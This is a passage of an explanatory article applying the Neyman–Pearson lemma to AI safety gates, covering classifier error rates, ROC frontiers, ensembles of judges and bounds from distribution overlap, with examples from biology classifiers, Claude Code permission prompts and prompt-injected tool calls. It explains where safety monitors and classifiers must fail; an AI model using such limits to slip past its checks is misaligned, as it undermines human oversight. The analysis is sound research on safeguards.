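# The Neyman–Pearson limit on safety gates: how many safe cases a classifier can accept while keeping false acceptances rare

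## Safety gates and their two error rates

A safety gate is a rule that accepts or rejects each item based on the item's observed features. Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, uses such a gate for requests that touch on biology. A classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts content into categories) determines whether Fable 5 answers the request or Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, does. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first set this classifier to block almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut diverted requests by about 85% in the company's tests.

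A gate like this can make two kinds of error. It can let through a request that helps someone build a weapon, or turn away a patient who wants help reading a lab result. Either error is easy to eliminate if we tolerate the other. Keeping both rare is hard, and when safe and unsafe items can look alike, there is a limit to how low any gate can keep the two error rates. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, gives that limit.

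### Scores, thresholds and the two rates

Most gates compute a score, a number that summarises how safe an item looks, and accept the item if the score reaches a threshold. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver-warning system of this type. The system simulates where the surrounding cars will go and uses the predicted distance to the nearest one as its score. If the score is too low, it rejects the situation by alerting the driver; otherwise it accepts the situation by staying silent. Whether the situation is dangerous depends on where the cars actually go, and the system has to act before anyone has observed that.

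Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets up the same problem for an AI system that proposes changes to its own parameters. Exhaustive simulation or a formal proof could settle whether a change is safe, but Scrivens assumes that this costs too much to do every time, so the gate works from a short list of measured features instead. Safe changes produce one distribution of features, written P+, and unsafe changes produce another, written P−. These are the safe and unsafe populations, and each gives the gate one rate:

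$$\delta = P^-(\text{gate accepts}), \qquad \text{TPR} = P^+(\text{gate accepts}).$$

The false acceptance rate δ is the probability that the gate accepts an item, given that the item is unsafe. The true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it accepts an item, given that the item is safe. Throughout, "positive" means "accepted as safe". The base rate π is the share of items reaching the gate that are unsafe.

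Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 50 of them are unsafe, so π is 5%. The gate accepts 2 of the 50 unsafe requests and 855 of the 950 safe ones, so δ is 2/50, or 4%, and TPR is 855/950, or 90%. The share of unsafe requests among those accepted is a different quantity, 2/857, which also depends on π.

Many published figures are neither δ nor TPR. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that pools safe and unsafe items across every subject. The same safeguards blocked nearly all biology queries at the time, and the average was presumably low because few sessions touched on biology. The 85% drop in diverted requests is also a pooled figure. It suggests that TPR rose a good deal, since most of those requests were probably harmless, but it doesn't show what δ was before or after.

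### The same rates under other names

Most harm detectors use the opposite convention, in which a "positive" is an item that the detector flags as unsafe. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the guardrail classifies as unsafe. In Scrivens's convention, that share is 1 − TPR, and a false positive is an unsafe item that the gate accepts.

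Statisticians call the two errors type I and type II. A hypothesis test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the evidence against it is strong enough. A type I error is rejecting a true null, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. The natural null for a safety gate is "this item is unsafe", so the gate accepts an item only if there is enough evidence that it is safe. A type I error is then a false acceptance. If the null is instead "this item is safe", the two types are swapped.

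| Rate | What the gate does | Name when "positive" means unsafe | Name when the null is "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | accepts an unsafe item | false negative rate, miss rate | type I error rate |
| 1 − δ | rejects an unsafe item | true positive rate, recall, sensitivity | 1 − type I error rate |
| TPR | accepts a safe item | true negative rate, specificity | power |
| 1 − TPR | rejects a safe item | false positive rate, false alarm rate | type II error rate |

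The second row is the easiest to misread, because a detector's "true positive rate" is 1 − δ, a different quantity from TPR as defined above.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, offer a good case to practise on. Their method has Anthropic's model Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Fable 5 it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. So it misses 22%, which makes δ 22% and TPR 99%. A reader who took the 1% for δ would be wrong by a factor of 22. For conversations of high priority the method flags 94%, and δ falls to 6%. (Since the rating comes after the reply, this is a monitor and not strictly a gate, but the arithmetic is the same.)

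The drop from 22% to 6% comes from changing the unsafe population while keeping the method the same. The safe population affects the results just as much, so a quoted TPR means little without knowing which safe items it was measured on. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a "true negative rate" on benign prompts, which is TPR here, for a detector called HERALD. The average is between 98.6% and 98.9%, depending on the underlying language model. The rate is 100% on computer code for all four models, but it falls as low as 93.9% on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so at worst about one harmless prompt in sixteen sets off the detector.

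The measured error rates also depend on who decided which items were unsafe. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a harmful-prompt answer rate, measured on 720 prompts, and a benign-prompt refusal rate, measured on 250. The first is close to δ, but it counts every answer to a prompt labelled "harmful", and nobody checked whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. Zhang and colleagues measure errors against the output of another classifier, which also makes mistakes.

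The measured error rate of Anthropic's biology gate depends on which of two workable definitions of "safe" is used. Anthropic wants the classifier to block virology, toxicology and other dual-use work (work that can be used for good or harm), even when the person asking is a legitimate researcher. For the successor model Fable 5.1, it describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so blocking a harmless virologist doesn't count as an error. If "safe" instead means that no harm would follow, the same block lowers TPR, the share of safe requests the gate accepts.

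### When safe and unsafe items look alike

A warning system can receive identical data at two different moments on the road. The nearby cars have the same positions and speeds, and the system's simulator makes the same prediction, but the car alongside then keeps to its lane in one case and swerves in the other. The system has to respond the same way both times (or, if it has a random element, with the same probabilities). If it stays silent, it misses the dangerous moment, and if it sounds the alert, it disturbs a driver who was in no danger.

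Overlap occurs when the gate receives the same observation from a safe item and an unsafe one. No threshold can separate the two, because they have the same score.

Computer security is the standard example for AI systems. A network administrator and an intruder can ask, in the same words, how to find the weak points in a piece of software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts requests to find vulnerabilities in an "ambiguous" class between benign and harmful ones, and the company's classifiers block that class. The security company Irregular points out that defenders and attackers both regularly use Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, which runs known attacks. Its *Navigating Dual-Use* concludes that any refusal policy will produce both kinds of error. The same overlap exists in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against,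 and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

In the security example, the two requests have identical wording, so what makes one unsafe must be who is asking and what that person will do with the answer. The item therefore has to include both. The gate observes only part of the item, and the overlap between safe and unsafe items depends on which part it observes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* policy lets users who want to do potentially high-risk security work verify their identity. A gate that receives a verified identity with the question may be able to separate two people it couldn't separate by the question alone. This reduces the overlap without changing the requests, though some overlap may remain because an attacker might have a verified account.

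Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University conclude from this that finding informative features matters more than choosing among classifiers. If the features have the same distribution in both classes, no technique can use them to tell the classes apart. A gate can sort every item with certainty when no observation could come from both classes.

Real gates fall between these extremes. One intermediate case is full overlap, in which every set of observations that safe items produce with positive probability is also one that unsafe items produce with positive probability. (Mathematicians say that P+ is absolutely continuous with respect to P−.) Under full overlap, no observation guarantees that an item is safe. Unsafe items may still produce observations that safe items never do, such as a request that announces a plan to attack a particular hospital, and a gate can reject those without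 rejecting any safe items.

Scrivens calls full overlap between safe and unsafe cases "structurally unavoidable" for gates on parameter changes. One argument is geometric. If safety boundaries are smooth and changes can land anywhere, every small region of the feature space contains both safe and unsafe changes. Another argument is that perfectly separable populations would make a gate unnecessary. This second argument doesn't establish full overlap, because populations can also overlap partially, so that some observations might guarantee safety while others leave the matter open. For gates on requests or actions, full overlap is therefore an assumption that needs checking, though it is a cautious one when the people behind the unsafe items are trying to look harmless.

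### Two useless gates and the plot between them

A gate that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a δ of 100%. People do run such gates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, but the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting turns all of these prompts off. A tired user can produce the same effect by approving every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the prompts and that over time they stop paying close attention. The 93% alone doesn't establish inattention, since a careful user would approve about as many if 93% of the commands were fine.

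A gate that rejects everything has a δ of zero and a TPR of zero. Luo and colleagues mention the equivalent for drivers, a system that always sounds the alert. It satisfies any limit on missed dangers but is useless. Scrivens calls this "vacuous safety".

A third useless gate ignores the item and accepts at random with a fixed probability q. It accepts safe and unsafe items at the same rate, so δ and TPR both equal q.

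Each of these gates is a point on a plot with δ on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The gate that rejects everything is at the bottom left corner, the gate that accepts everything is at the top right, and the random gates fill the diagonal between them. A useful gate lies above that diagonal. The ideal gate is at the top left corner, where it accepts every safe item and no unsafe ones.

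Changing the threshold moves a gate across the plot. Suppose a gate gives each request a score from 1 to 4, with 4 looking safest. Of the safe requests, 60% score 4, 25% score 3, 10% score 2 and 5% score 1. Of the unsafe requests, the shares are 4%, 16%, 30% and 50%. The possible thresholds give five points:

| Scores the gate accepts | δ | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4% | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 20% | 85% |
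| 2, 3 and 4 | 50% | 95% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

The curve through such points is usually called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) introduces it through diagnostic testing and cites a 1954 paper on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Papers that treat "unsafe" as the positive class plot the share of unsafe items caught against the share of safe items flagged, so a gate at (δ, TPR) here appears at (1 − TPR, 1 − δ) there. For example, the self-assessment method moves from (22%, 99%) to (1%, 78%). The top left corner is best on both plots.

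Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls the safety margin. Widening this margin moves the gate down and to the left along its curve, because it blocks more benign requests and misses fewer harmful ones. For the August biology update, Anthropic instead rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data, which changes the scores themselves and can put the gate on a different curve.

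A gate on the plot is better than another if it has a lower δ and a higher TPR. If one gate has the lower δ and the other the higher TPR, the choice depends on how harmful each error is. Removing every gate that is worse than another in this way leaves the frontier, the curve that gives the highest TPR any gate using the same observations can reach at each δ. In the example, a δ below 4% would require rejecting some of the requests that score 4, and a gate that observes only the score cannot tell those requests apart.

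## Finding the best possible gate: the Neyman–Pearson lemma

A gate that observes only a score from 1 to 4 has sixteen sets of scores it could accept, so we can find the best ones by trying them all. With 100 possible observations there are more than 10³⁰ sets, and a written request can take far more than 100 forms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this search unnecessary. To find the best gate at any false acceptance rate, we need only each observation's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is among safe items than among unsafe ones.

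### How Neyman and Pearson posed the problem

In late 1926, the statistician Egon Pearson wrote to his colleague Jerzy Neyman about the logic of statistical tests. Neyman was little help at first. He later admitted that he hadn't noticed the problems that bothered Pearson, as Kendall, Bartlett and Page recount in their obituary of him. Statisticians at the time would compute a figure from their data and reject a hypothesis if the figure was extreme, but they had no general method for choosing which figure to compute. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) remarked that "a happy intuition" had often settled the choice.

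In their paper, Neyman and Pearson doubted that a probability calculation could show whether a single hypothesis was true. They looked instead for a rule of behaviour such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". A safety gate is a rule of this kind. It can't establish that a particular request is harmless, but its owner can control how often it errs over many requests.

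Neyman and Pearson compared the balance between the two types of error to an old question of Laplace's, about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. They left that balance to the investigator. The mathematical task is to fix the rate of one error and make the other as rare as possible. If the hypothesis under test is "this item is unsafe", the task becomes

$$\text{maximise TPR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \le \delta_0,$$

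where δ₀ is the highest false acceptance rate that the gate's owner will tolerate. Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, write the problem in the same form for a selector that should accept inputs like those a classifier was built for and reject unfamiliar ones.

Neyman later recalled that he and Pearson needed about five years to formulate the question. The key step came to him one evening in Warsaw, as his wife called from outside that it was time for the cinema. Fisher refereed their paper for the Royal Society, called it a considerable advance and recommended publication (*Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, 1932).

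### Five signals and a limited allowance

Suppose a gate observes one of five signals for each item:

| Signal | Share of safe items | Share of unsafe items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 1/10 |

We can treat δ₀ as an allowance, and each signal we accept uses part of it. Signal 1 uses 1 percentage point and adds 40 points of TPR. Signal 2 uses 4 points and adds 30, while signal 3 uses 15 and adds only 15. A signal's likelihood ratio is the TPR it adds per point of allowance it uses, so the best plan is to accept signals in order of their ratios, highest first, until the allowance runs out.

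| Limit on δ | Best gate | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | accepts signals 1 and 2 | 70% |
| 2% | accepts signal 1, and signal 2 a quarter of the time | 47.5% |
| 1% | accepts signal 1 | 40% |
| 0.1% | accepts signal 1 a tenth of the time | 4% |
| 0 | accepts nothing | 0% |

With a limit of 2%, accepting signal 1 uses one percentage point. The gate can use the other point to accept a quarter of the items with signal 2, which adds a quarter of 30%, or 7.5 percentage points, to the share of safe items accepted. With a limit of zero, the gate can't accept any signal, because unsafe items produce all five. Whenever unsafe items can produce every signal that safe items do, a gate that never accepts an unsafe item can't accept a safe one either.

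TPR falls steeply as δ approaches zero. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% lowers TPR by 30 points, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 36. The best gate can also go against the evidence about an individual item. At a limit of 1%, it rejects every item with signal 2, though that signal is 7.5 times as common among safe items as among unsafe ones. At a limit of 50%, it accepts items with signal 4, which is three times as common among unsafe items. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, points out that optimal tests in general can favour the less likely hypothesis like this. The limit on δ determines the likelihood ratio an item needs to be accepted, and that ratio need not be 1.

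Accepting signal 2 "a quarter of the time" means that the gate makes a random choice. Without randomisation, a gate with a 2% limit could accept only signal 1, and its TPR would drop to 40%. The loss can be far larger. *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses* (Dudley, 2003) gives an example with three possible outcomes and a 5% limit. In terms of a gate, only one outcome can be accepted every time without exceeding the limit, and it covers just 0.2% of safe items. Another outcome covers 99% of safe items but also 15% of unsafe ones. Accepting that outcome one time in three lets through exactly 5% of unsafe items and gives a TPR of 33%.

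Dudley adds that practitioners very rarely use randomised tests, because no experimenter wants a result to depend on a coin toss. In a gate, randomisation also lets a user whose request fails send it again and get another toss. It matters little when scores are fine-grained, since very few items land exactly on the threshold. The lemma includes randomisation because it lets a gate use up its allowance exactly, which makes the theory much cleaner.

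### The lemma and its proof

Write p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) for the probabilities that a safe item and an unsafe item produce the observation x. A gate is a function φ that gives each observation a probability of acceptance between 0 and 1. Its two rates are

$$\text{TPR}(\varphi) = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,p^+(x), \qquad \delta(\varphi) = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,p^-(x).$$

For continuous observations, p⁺ and p⁻ are densities, and integrals replace the sums. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), and it counts as infinite if only safe items produce x.

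**Neyman–Pearson lemma.** Let δ₀ be any limit from 0 to 1.

1. There are a threshold k and a tie probability γ for which the gate

$$\varphi^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L(x) > k \\ \gamma & \text{if } L(x) = k \\ 0 & \text{if } L(x) < k \end{cases}$$

has a false acceptance rate of exactly δ₀.

2. No gate with a false acceptance rate of δ₀ or less has a higher TPR than φ*.

3. Any other gate that equals this TPR within the limit makes the same decisions as φ*, except possibly where L(x) = k or where x has probability zero. It also uses the whole allowance, unless its TPR is already 100%.

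To prove part 1, start with a very high threshold and lower it. The share of unsafe items with a ratio above the threshold starts near zero and rises. Take k to be the lowest threshold at which that share is still no more than δ₀. If the share equals δ₀, set γ = 0. Otherwise part of the allowance is left over, and γ is the leftover part divided by the share of unsafe items whose ratio is exactly k:

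$$\gamma = \frac{\delta_0 - P^-(L > k)}{P^-(L = k)}.$$

In the example with a 2% limit, k is 7.5 and γ is (2% − 1%)/4%, or 1/4. If δ₀ is zero, k is infinite and γ is 1, so the gate accepts only observations that unsafe items never produce. No gate with δ = 0 can accept more than that, which proves part 2 for this case.

For a positive δ₀, the proof of part 2 rests on one inequality. Let φ be any rival gate with δ(φ) ≤ δ₀. Then, for every observation x,

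$$\bigl(\varphi^*(x) - \varphi(x)\bigr)\bigl(p^+(x) - k\,p^-(x)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

- If L(x) > k, the second bracket is positive. Here φ* is 1 and φ is at most 1, so the first bracket is zero or positive.
- If L(x) < k, the second bracket is negative. Here φ* is 0 and φ is at least 0, so the first bracket is zero or negative.
- If L(x) = k, the second bracket is zero.

The product is never negative, so its sum over all observations isn't negative either. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

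$$\text{TPR}(\varphi^*) - \text{TPR}(\varphi) \;\ge\; k\,\bigl(\delta(\varphi^*) - \delta(\varphi)\bigr).$$

By construction δ(φ*) = δ₀, and the rival's δ is at most δ₀, so the bracket on the right is zero or positive. Since k is also zero or positive, the rival's TPR can't exceed that of φ*.

Part 3 follows from the same lines. If the two TPRs are equal, every term in the sum must be zero, so φ and φ* agree wherever L(x) ≠ k. The right-hand side must also be zero, so the rival gate uses the whole allowance unless k = 0. If k = 0, the best gate accepts every safe item.

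For example, a rival gate with the same δ of 2% could accept signal 2 half the time and reject everything else, which gives a TPR of 15%. It differs from the best gate only on signals 1 and 2. The product in the inequality is 1 × (0.40 − 7.5 × 0.01) = 0.325 on signal 1 and zero on signal 2. The sum, 0.325, equals the gap between the best gate's TPR of 47.5% and the rival's 15%.

Dudley gives this proof in more generality and credits a textbook by Lehmann. Neyman and Pearson worked with continuous densities and no randomisation. They took the best acceptance region and a rival region with the same probability under the hypothesis being tested, then removed the part that the two shared. The remainders also had equal probability under that hypothesis. But the ratio was above k in the best region's remainder and below k in the rival's, so the rival region had a lower probability under the alternative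 hypothesis.

The lemma covers one decision at a time, with a single fixed distribution for each population. If the unsafe class contains several distributions, there may be no single best gate. Scrivens builds on the lemma for long series of decisions.

### The shape of the frontier

The frontier for the five signals runs from (0%, 0%) through (1%, 40%), (5%, 70%), (20%, 85%) and (50%, 95%) to (100%, 100%), with straight lines in between. Along each line the gate accepts a growing share of the cases with one signal, so the slope is that signal's likelihood ratio: 40, then 7.5, 1, 1/3 and 1/10. The slopes can only fall, because the gate accepts the signals with the highest ratios first. The frontier is therefore concave, meaning it never bends upwards.

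The proof gives the same result for any pair of populations. The inequality just before the last step holds for every gate, including gates that exceed the limit, and we can rearrange it as

$$\text{TPR}(\varphi) \;\le\; \text{TPR}(\varphi^*) + k\,\bigl(\delta(\varphi) - \delta_0\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope k through the best gate's point on the plot. No gate lies above this line, so the frontier touches it at δ₀ and never rises above it. A curve with such a line at every point is concave, and where it is smooth its slope is k. The textbook chapter *Proper ROC models* notes that the slope equals the likelihood ratio whatever formula describes the two populations. At the current setting, k is the amount of TPR lost per unit reduction in δ. In the example, lowering δ from 2% to 1% would reduce TPR by 7.5 points, and below 1% the rate of loss jumps to 40 points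 of TPR per point of δ.

Evans also shows that the best gate beats a gate that accepts at random at every δ strictly between 0 and 1, unless the safe and unsafe populations are identical. Even a small difference lifts the frontier above the diagonal, though perhaps not by enough to be useful.

ROC curves from real classifiers are often not concave. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, complain that everyone describes ROC curves as concave and then uses curves that aren't. A dent in the curve means that the score ranks some items in the wrong order. Suppose a gate wrongly scores signal 3 above signal 2, and lowering its threshold moves it from (1%, 40%) to (16%, 55%) and then to (20%, 85%). At a δ of 16% its TPR is 55%. Choosing at random between the first and last of these thresholds, with the right odds,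 would raise the TPR to about 75%. Correcting the order of the signals and then randomising between thresholds would raise it to 81%. Some apparent dents in a measured curve are just noise from a small test set.

The gate needs the right order and nothing more. If a score always rises when the likelihood ratio rises, a threshold on the score accepts the same items as a threshold on the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is one such score. The probability that an item is safe given what the gate observes is another:

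$$P(\text{safe} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,L(x)}{(1-\pi)\,L(x) + \pi}.$$

At a base rate π of 5%, this probability is 99.9% for signal 1 and 99.3% for signal 2. At 50%, it is 97.6% and 88.2%. The order of the signals stays the same, so a classifier trained on a mixture with the wrong share of unsafe items can still reach the frontier if someone resets the threshold.

Ranking cases by a raw measurement may not put them in order of likelihood ratio. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the ratio rises steadily with the measurement, so a single threshold on the measurement is optimal. A single threshold is not optimal if the widths differ. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the widths differ and the best region is the inside or the outside of a sphere.

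### Why larger models and ensembles can't pass the frontier

Owners of a weak gate often respond by adding machinery, such as a larger model, a vote among several models, or a wrapper, which is code that (for example) rephrases each request and runs the classifier again. None of these can beat the frontier if it works from the same observations as before. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) states this as a theorem about gates on the actions of AI agents. In Ray's terms, the theorem gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks (1 − TPR) at each miss rate (δ).

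Suppose a wrapper sends a request to ten models, lets them debate and then takes a vote. However complicated this system is, it accepts each observation x with some probability φ(x). The proof compares φ* with every function φ, including this one. The theorem does assume that the distribution of observations doesn't depend on the gate, which can fail if an agent reacts to a block by trying something else.

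Ensembles can still be worth building because they can outperform their members. Suppose one judge accepts signals 1 and 3, with δ = 16% and TPR = 55%, and another accepts signals 1 and 4, with δ = 31% and TPR = 50%. A gate that accepts only when both judges do accepts only signal 1. Its δ is 1% and its TPR is 40%, which puts it on the frontier, although both judges are well below it.

Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007) use the lemma in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* to find the best rule for combining classifiers. They treat each pattern of verdicts as an observation with its own likelihood ratio. But verdicts can lose information. Both judges in the example reject signals 2 and 5, so a gate that gets only their verdicts can't tell those signals apart. With a 5% limit, its best TPR is 44%, compared with 70% for a gate that gets the signals themselves.

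Many systems block an action if any one of several judges flags it. Ray gives bounds on the error rates of this design. If two judges each accept 10% of unsafe actions and reject 10% of safe ones, together they accept between 0% and 10% of unsafe actions and reject between 10% and 20% of safe ones. The exact rates depend on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same actions, so using two copies of one model will probably help little.

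A larger model can help if it estimates the likelihood ratio better, which moves the gate up towards the frontier. Ray's data show how hard it is to establish that a gate has reached the frontier, even when larger models seem to have stopped improving it. In Ray's test, 23 judges scored the same 132 instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 of them goals of attacks. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. No judge was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model that scored 0.813. But the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.1 or more, and Ray concludes that it shows neither a tie nor a ceiling.

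### Falling short of the frontier

Better design or training can fix a gate that falls below the frontier. Another of Ray's experiments separates this shortfall from the limit itself. It uses 123 pairs of tool calls, where both calls in a pair have the same action and instruction, but one instruction comes from the user and the other from the output of an untrusted tool. A judge given only the action cannot exceed 50% accuracy in picking out the unauthorised call, however capable it is. With the source as well, the maximum is 100%. When Ray gave three language models the source, the 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 50%, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 56%, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 97%. All three had the same information, so the differences come from how well they used it.

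A sensible-looking score can waste information. Neyman and Pearson calculated how much this reduces detection when five measurements come from a bell curve with a known mean, and the question is whether the spread is larger than a standard value. They suspected that people had often used the sample variance here, which measures spread around the average of the five measurements. The likelihood ratio depends on the spread around the known mean instead. With the type I error rate fixed at 1%, a test based on the known mean detects a doubled spread 58% of the time, against 51% for the sample variance. For a tripled spread, the figures are 89% and 83%.

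Průša and Franc describe a more recent case, in which researchers built a selector to reject both unfamiliar inputs and inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong. The selector combined two scores with a nonlinear formula chosen by hand. Others later derived the optimal rule for that problem, a weighted sum of the two scores, and it consistently did better.

In these cases the best possible gate was known or easy to derive. For most real data, nobody can write down p⁺ and p⁻, so it is hard to tell how much of a gate's error a better gate could avoid. Particle physicists have made the most direct attempt to measure this. They classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, by the kind of particle that started them. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained generative models on 10 million simulated jets from top quarks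 and 10 million ordinary jets, then used the models to produce synthetic jets. Because the models assign an exact probability to each jet, the researchers could compute the true likelihood ratio for the synthetic data and compare trained classifiers with the optimum.

At a TPR of 50%, the best classifiers let through about one ordinary jet in 550, while the likelihood ratio let through one in 3,300. Increasing the training set for one classifier from 1 million to 10 million jets of each kind made little difference. That classifier matched the optimum when the jets contained only their first one or two particles, but fell behind when they contained more than five. Geuskens and colleagues concluded that even the best classifiers fail to capture the full complexity of a jet.

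A year later, Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, argued that most of this gap came from the generative model. An improved model of the same type, which treats a jet as a sequence of tokens, as a language model treats text, gave an even larger gap. A different type of generative model, trained on the same simulated jets, gave an optimum within a factor of two of the best classifier. To find out which was right, the team trained the token-based model on jets from the other model, for which they could compute the true frontier. An accurate copy would have had the same frontier, but the copy's was far higher, so the token-based model had exaggerated the differences between the two kinds of jet. Pang and colleagues found signs of overfitting, which may be the cause.

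This seems like strong evidence against the original figure of 3,300, although the rival model isn't perfect either, because a classifier could partly distinguish its jets from the simulated ones. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) later applied the original method to jets from three other particles. (Reyes-González also worked on the 2024 paper.) The gap is much smaller for these particles and nearly closes in some cases, but it remains large for top quarks. They now say the estimated limit needs careful interpretation, and they don't offer a definitive value.

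The owner of a safety gate faces the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because requests and actions are harder to model than simulated jets. A gate's test results give a lower bound on the frontier, apart from sampling error. An upper bound requires a model of both the safe and the unsafe cases, and if that model exaggerates the difference between them, a gate already close to its limit will look badly trained.

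## Working out the ceiling from the overlap

If we know how the safe and unsafe populations are distributed, we can calculate the frontier without training a classifier. For two bell curves of equal width, the frontier depends only on the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. For less regular populations, several standard inequalities give upper bounds on TPR using only a summary of how much the two populations differ. At the low false acceptance rates that safety gates need, some of these bounds are close to the true maximum and others are almost useless.

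### Two bell curves

Suppose the scores of unsafe items follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of safe items follow the same curve shifted up by Δ. This separation Δ is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. The likelihood ratio at a score x is

$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-\Delta)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{\Delta x - \Delta^2/2}.$$

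The ratio rises with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best gate accepts every score above some threshold t. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. An unsafe item scores above t with probability Φ(−t), so a gate with a false acceptance rate of δ has t = −Φ⁻¹(δ). A safe item scores above t with probability Φ(Δ − t). Substituting for t gives the frontier:

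$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\bigr).$$

For example, Φ⁻¹(0.1%) is −3.09, so with a separation of 3 the best gate has a TPR of Φ(−0.09), or 46%.

| δ | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 76.4% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 37.2% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 46.4% | 81.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 4.3% | 23.6% | 61.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.055% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 39.6% |
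| one in a million | 0.0087% | 0.29% | 4.0% | 22.6% |
| *Area under the curve* | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.983 | 0.998 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random safe item scores higher than a random unsafe one. The difference between their scores has mean Δ and standard deviation √2, so the area is Φ(Δ/√2). Even with an area of 0.983, a gate rejects more than half of safe items at a δ of 0.1% and 96% of them at a δ of one in a million. The area can be high despite these rejection rates because it averages TPR over every δ from 0 to 100%, and the range below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to it.

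The best of Ray's 23 judges had an area of 0.858. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, Δ would be about 1.5, and the judge would accept 21% of safe items at a δ of 1%.

We can also turn the formula round to find the separation that a target requires:

$$\Delta = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\delta).$$

Accepting 90% of safe items requires a separation of 3.6 when δ is 1%, 4.4 when δ is 0.1%, and 6.0 when δ is one in a million.

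Privacy researchers use the same formula. Someone who sees a published statistic may try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, and adding random noise to the statistic makes this harder. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) measures the protection by the Δ of two bell curves that are at least as easy to tell apart as the statistic's distributions with and without that record. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates the ratio of TPR to δ. For a Δ of 1, the ratio is 9.2 at a δ of 1%, 18.3 at 0.1% and 54.8 at 0.001%. A stricter gate accepts fewer safe items, but the items it accepts are more likely to be safe.

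The formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve even far from the centre. At a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, and most data sets contain no unsafe items that far out. An owner who measures the area under the curve and reads the ceiling from the bottom of the table is therefore guessing about a range of scores where the data probably has no unsafe examples.

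### Bounds that need less knowledge

Most owners can't write down both distributions, but they may know something about how different the two are. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of observations. The observations a gate accepts are one such set, so

$$\text{TPR} \le \delta + \text{TV}.$$

The same limit applies to randomised gates, because they average over such sets. For bell curves with a separation of 1, TV is 38.3%. The bound is exact for the gate that accepts whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, which has a δ of 30.9% and a TPR of 69.1%. At a δ of 0.1%, however, the bound on TPR is 38.4%, about 21 times the true maximum.

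The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln L over safe items. A gate condenses each observation into a single bit, accept or reject, and by the data-processing inequality no such condensing can increase the divergence. The divergence between the gate's decisions on safe and unsafe items therefore can't exceed the divergence between the populations:

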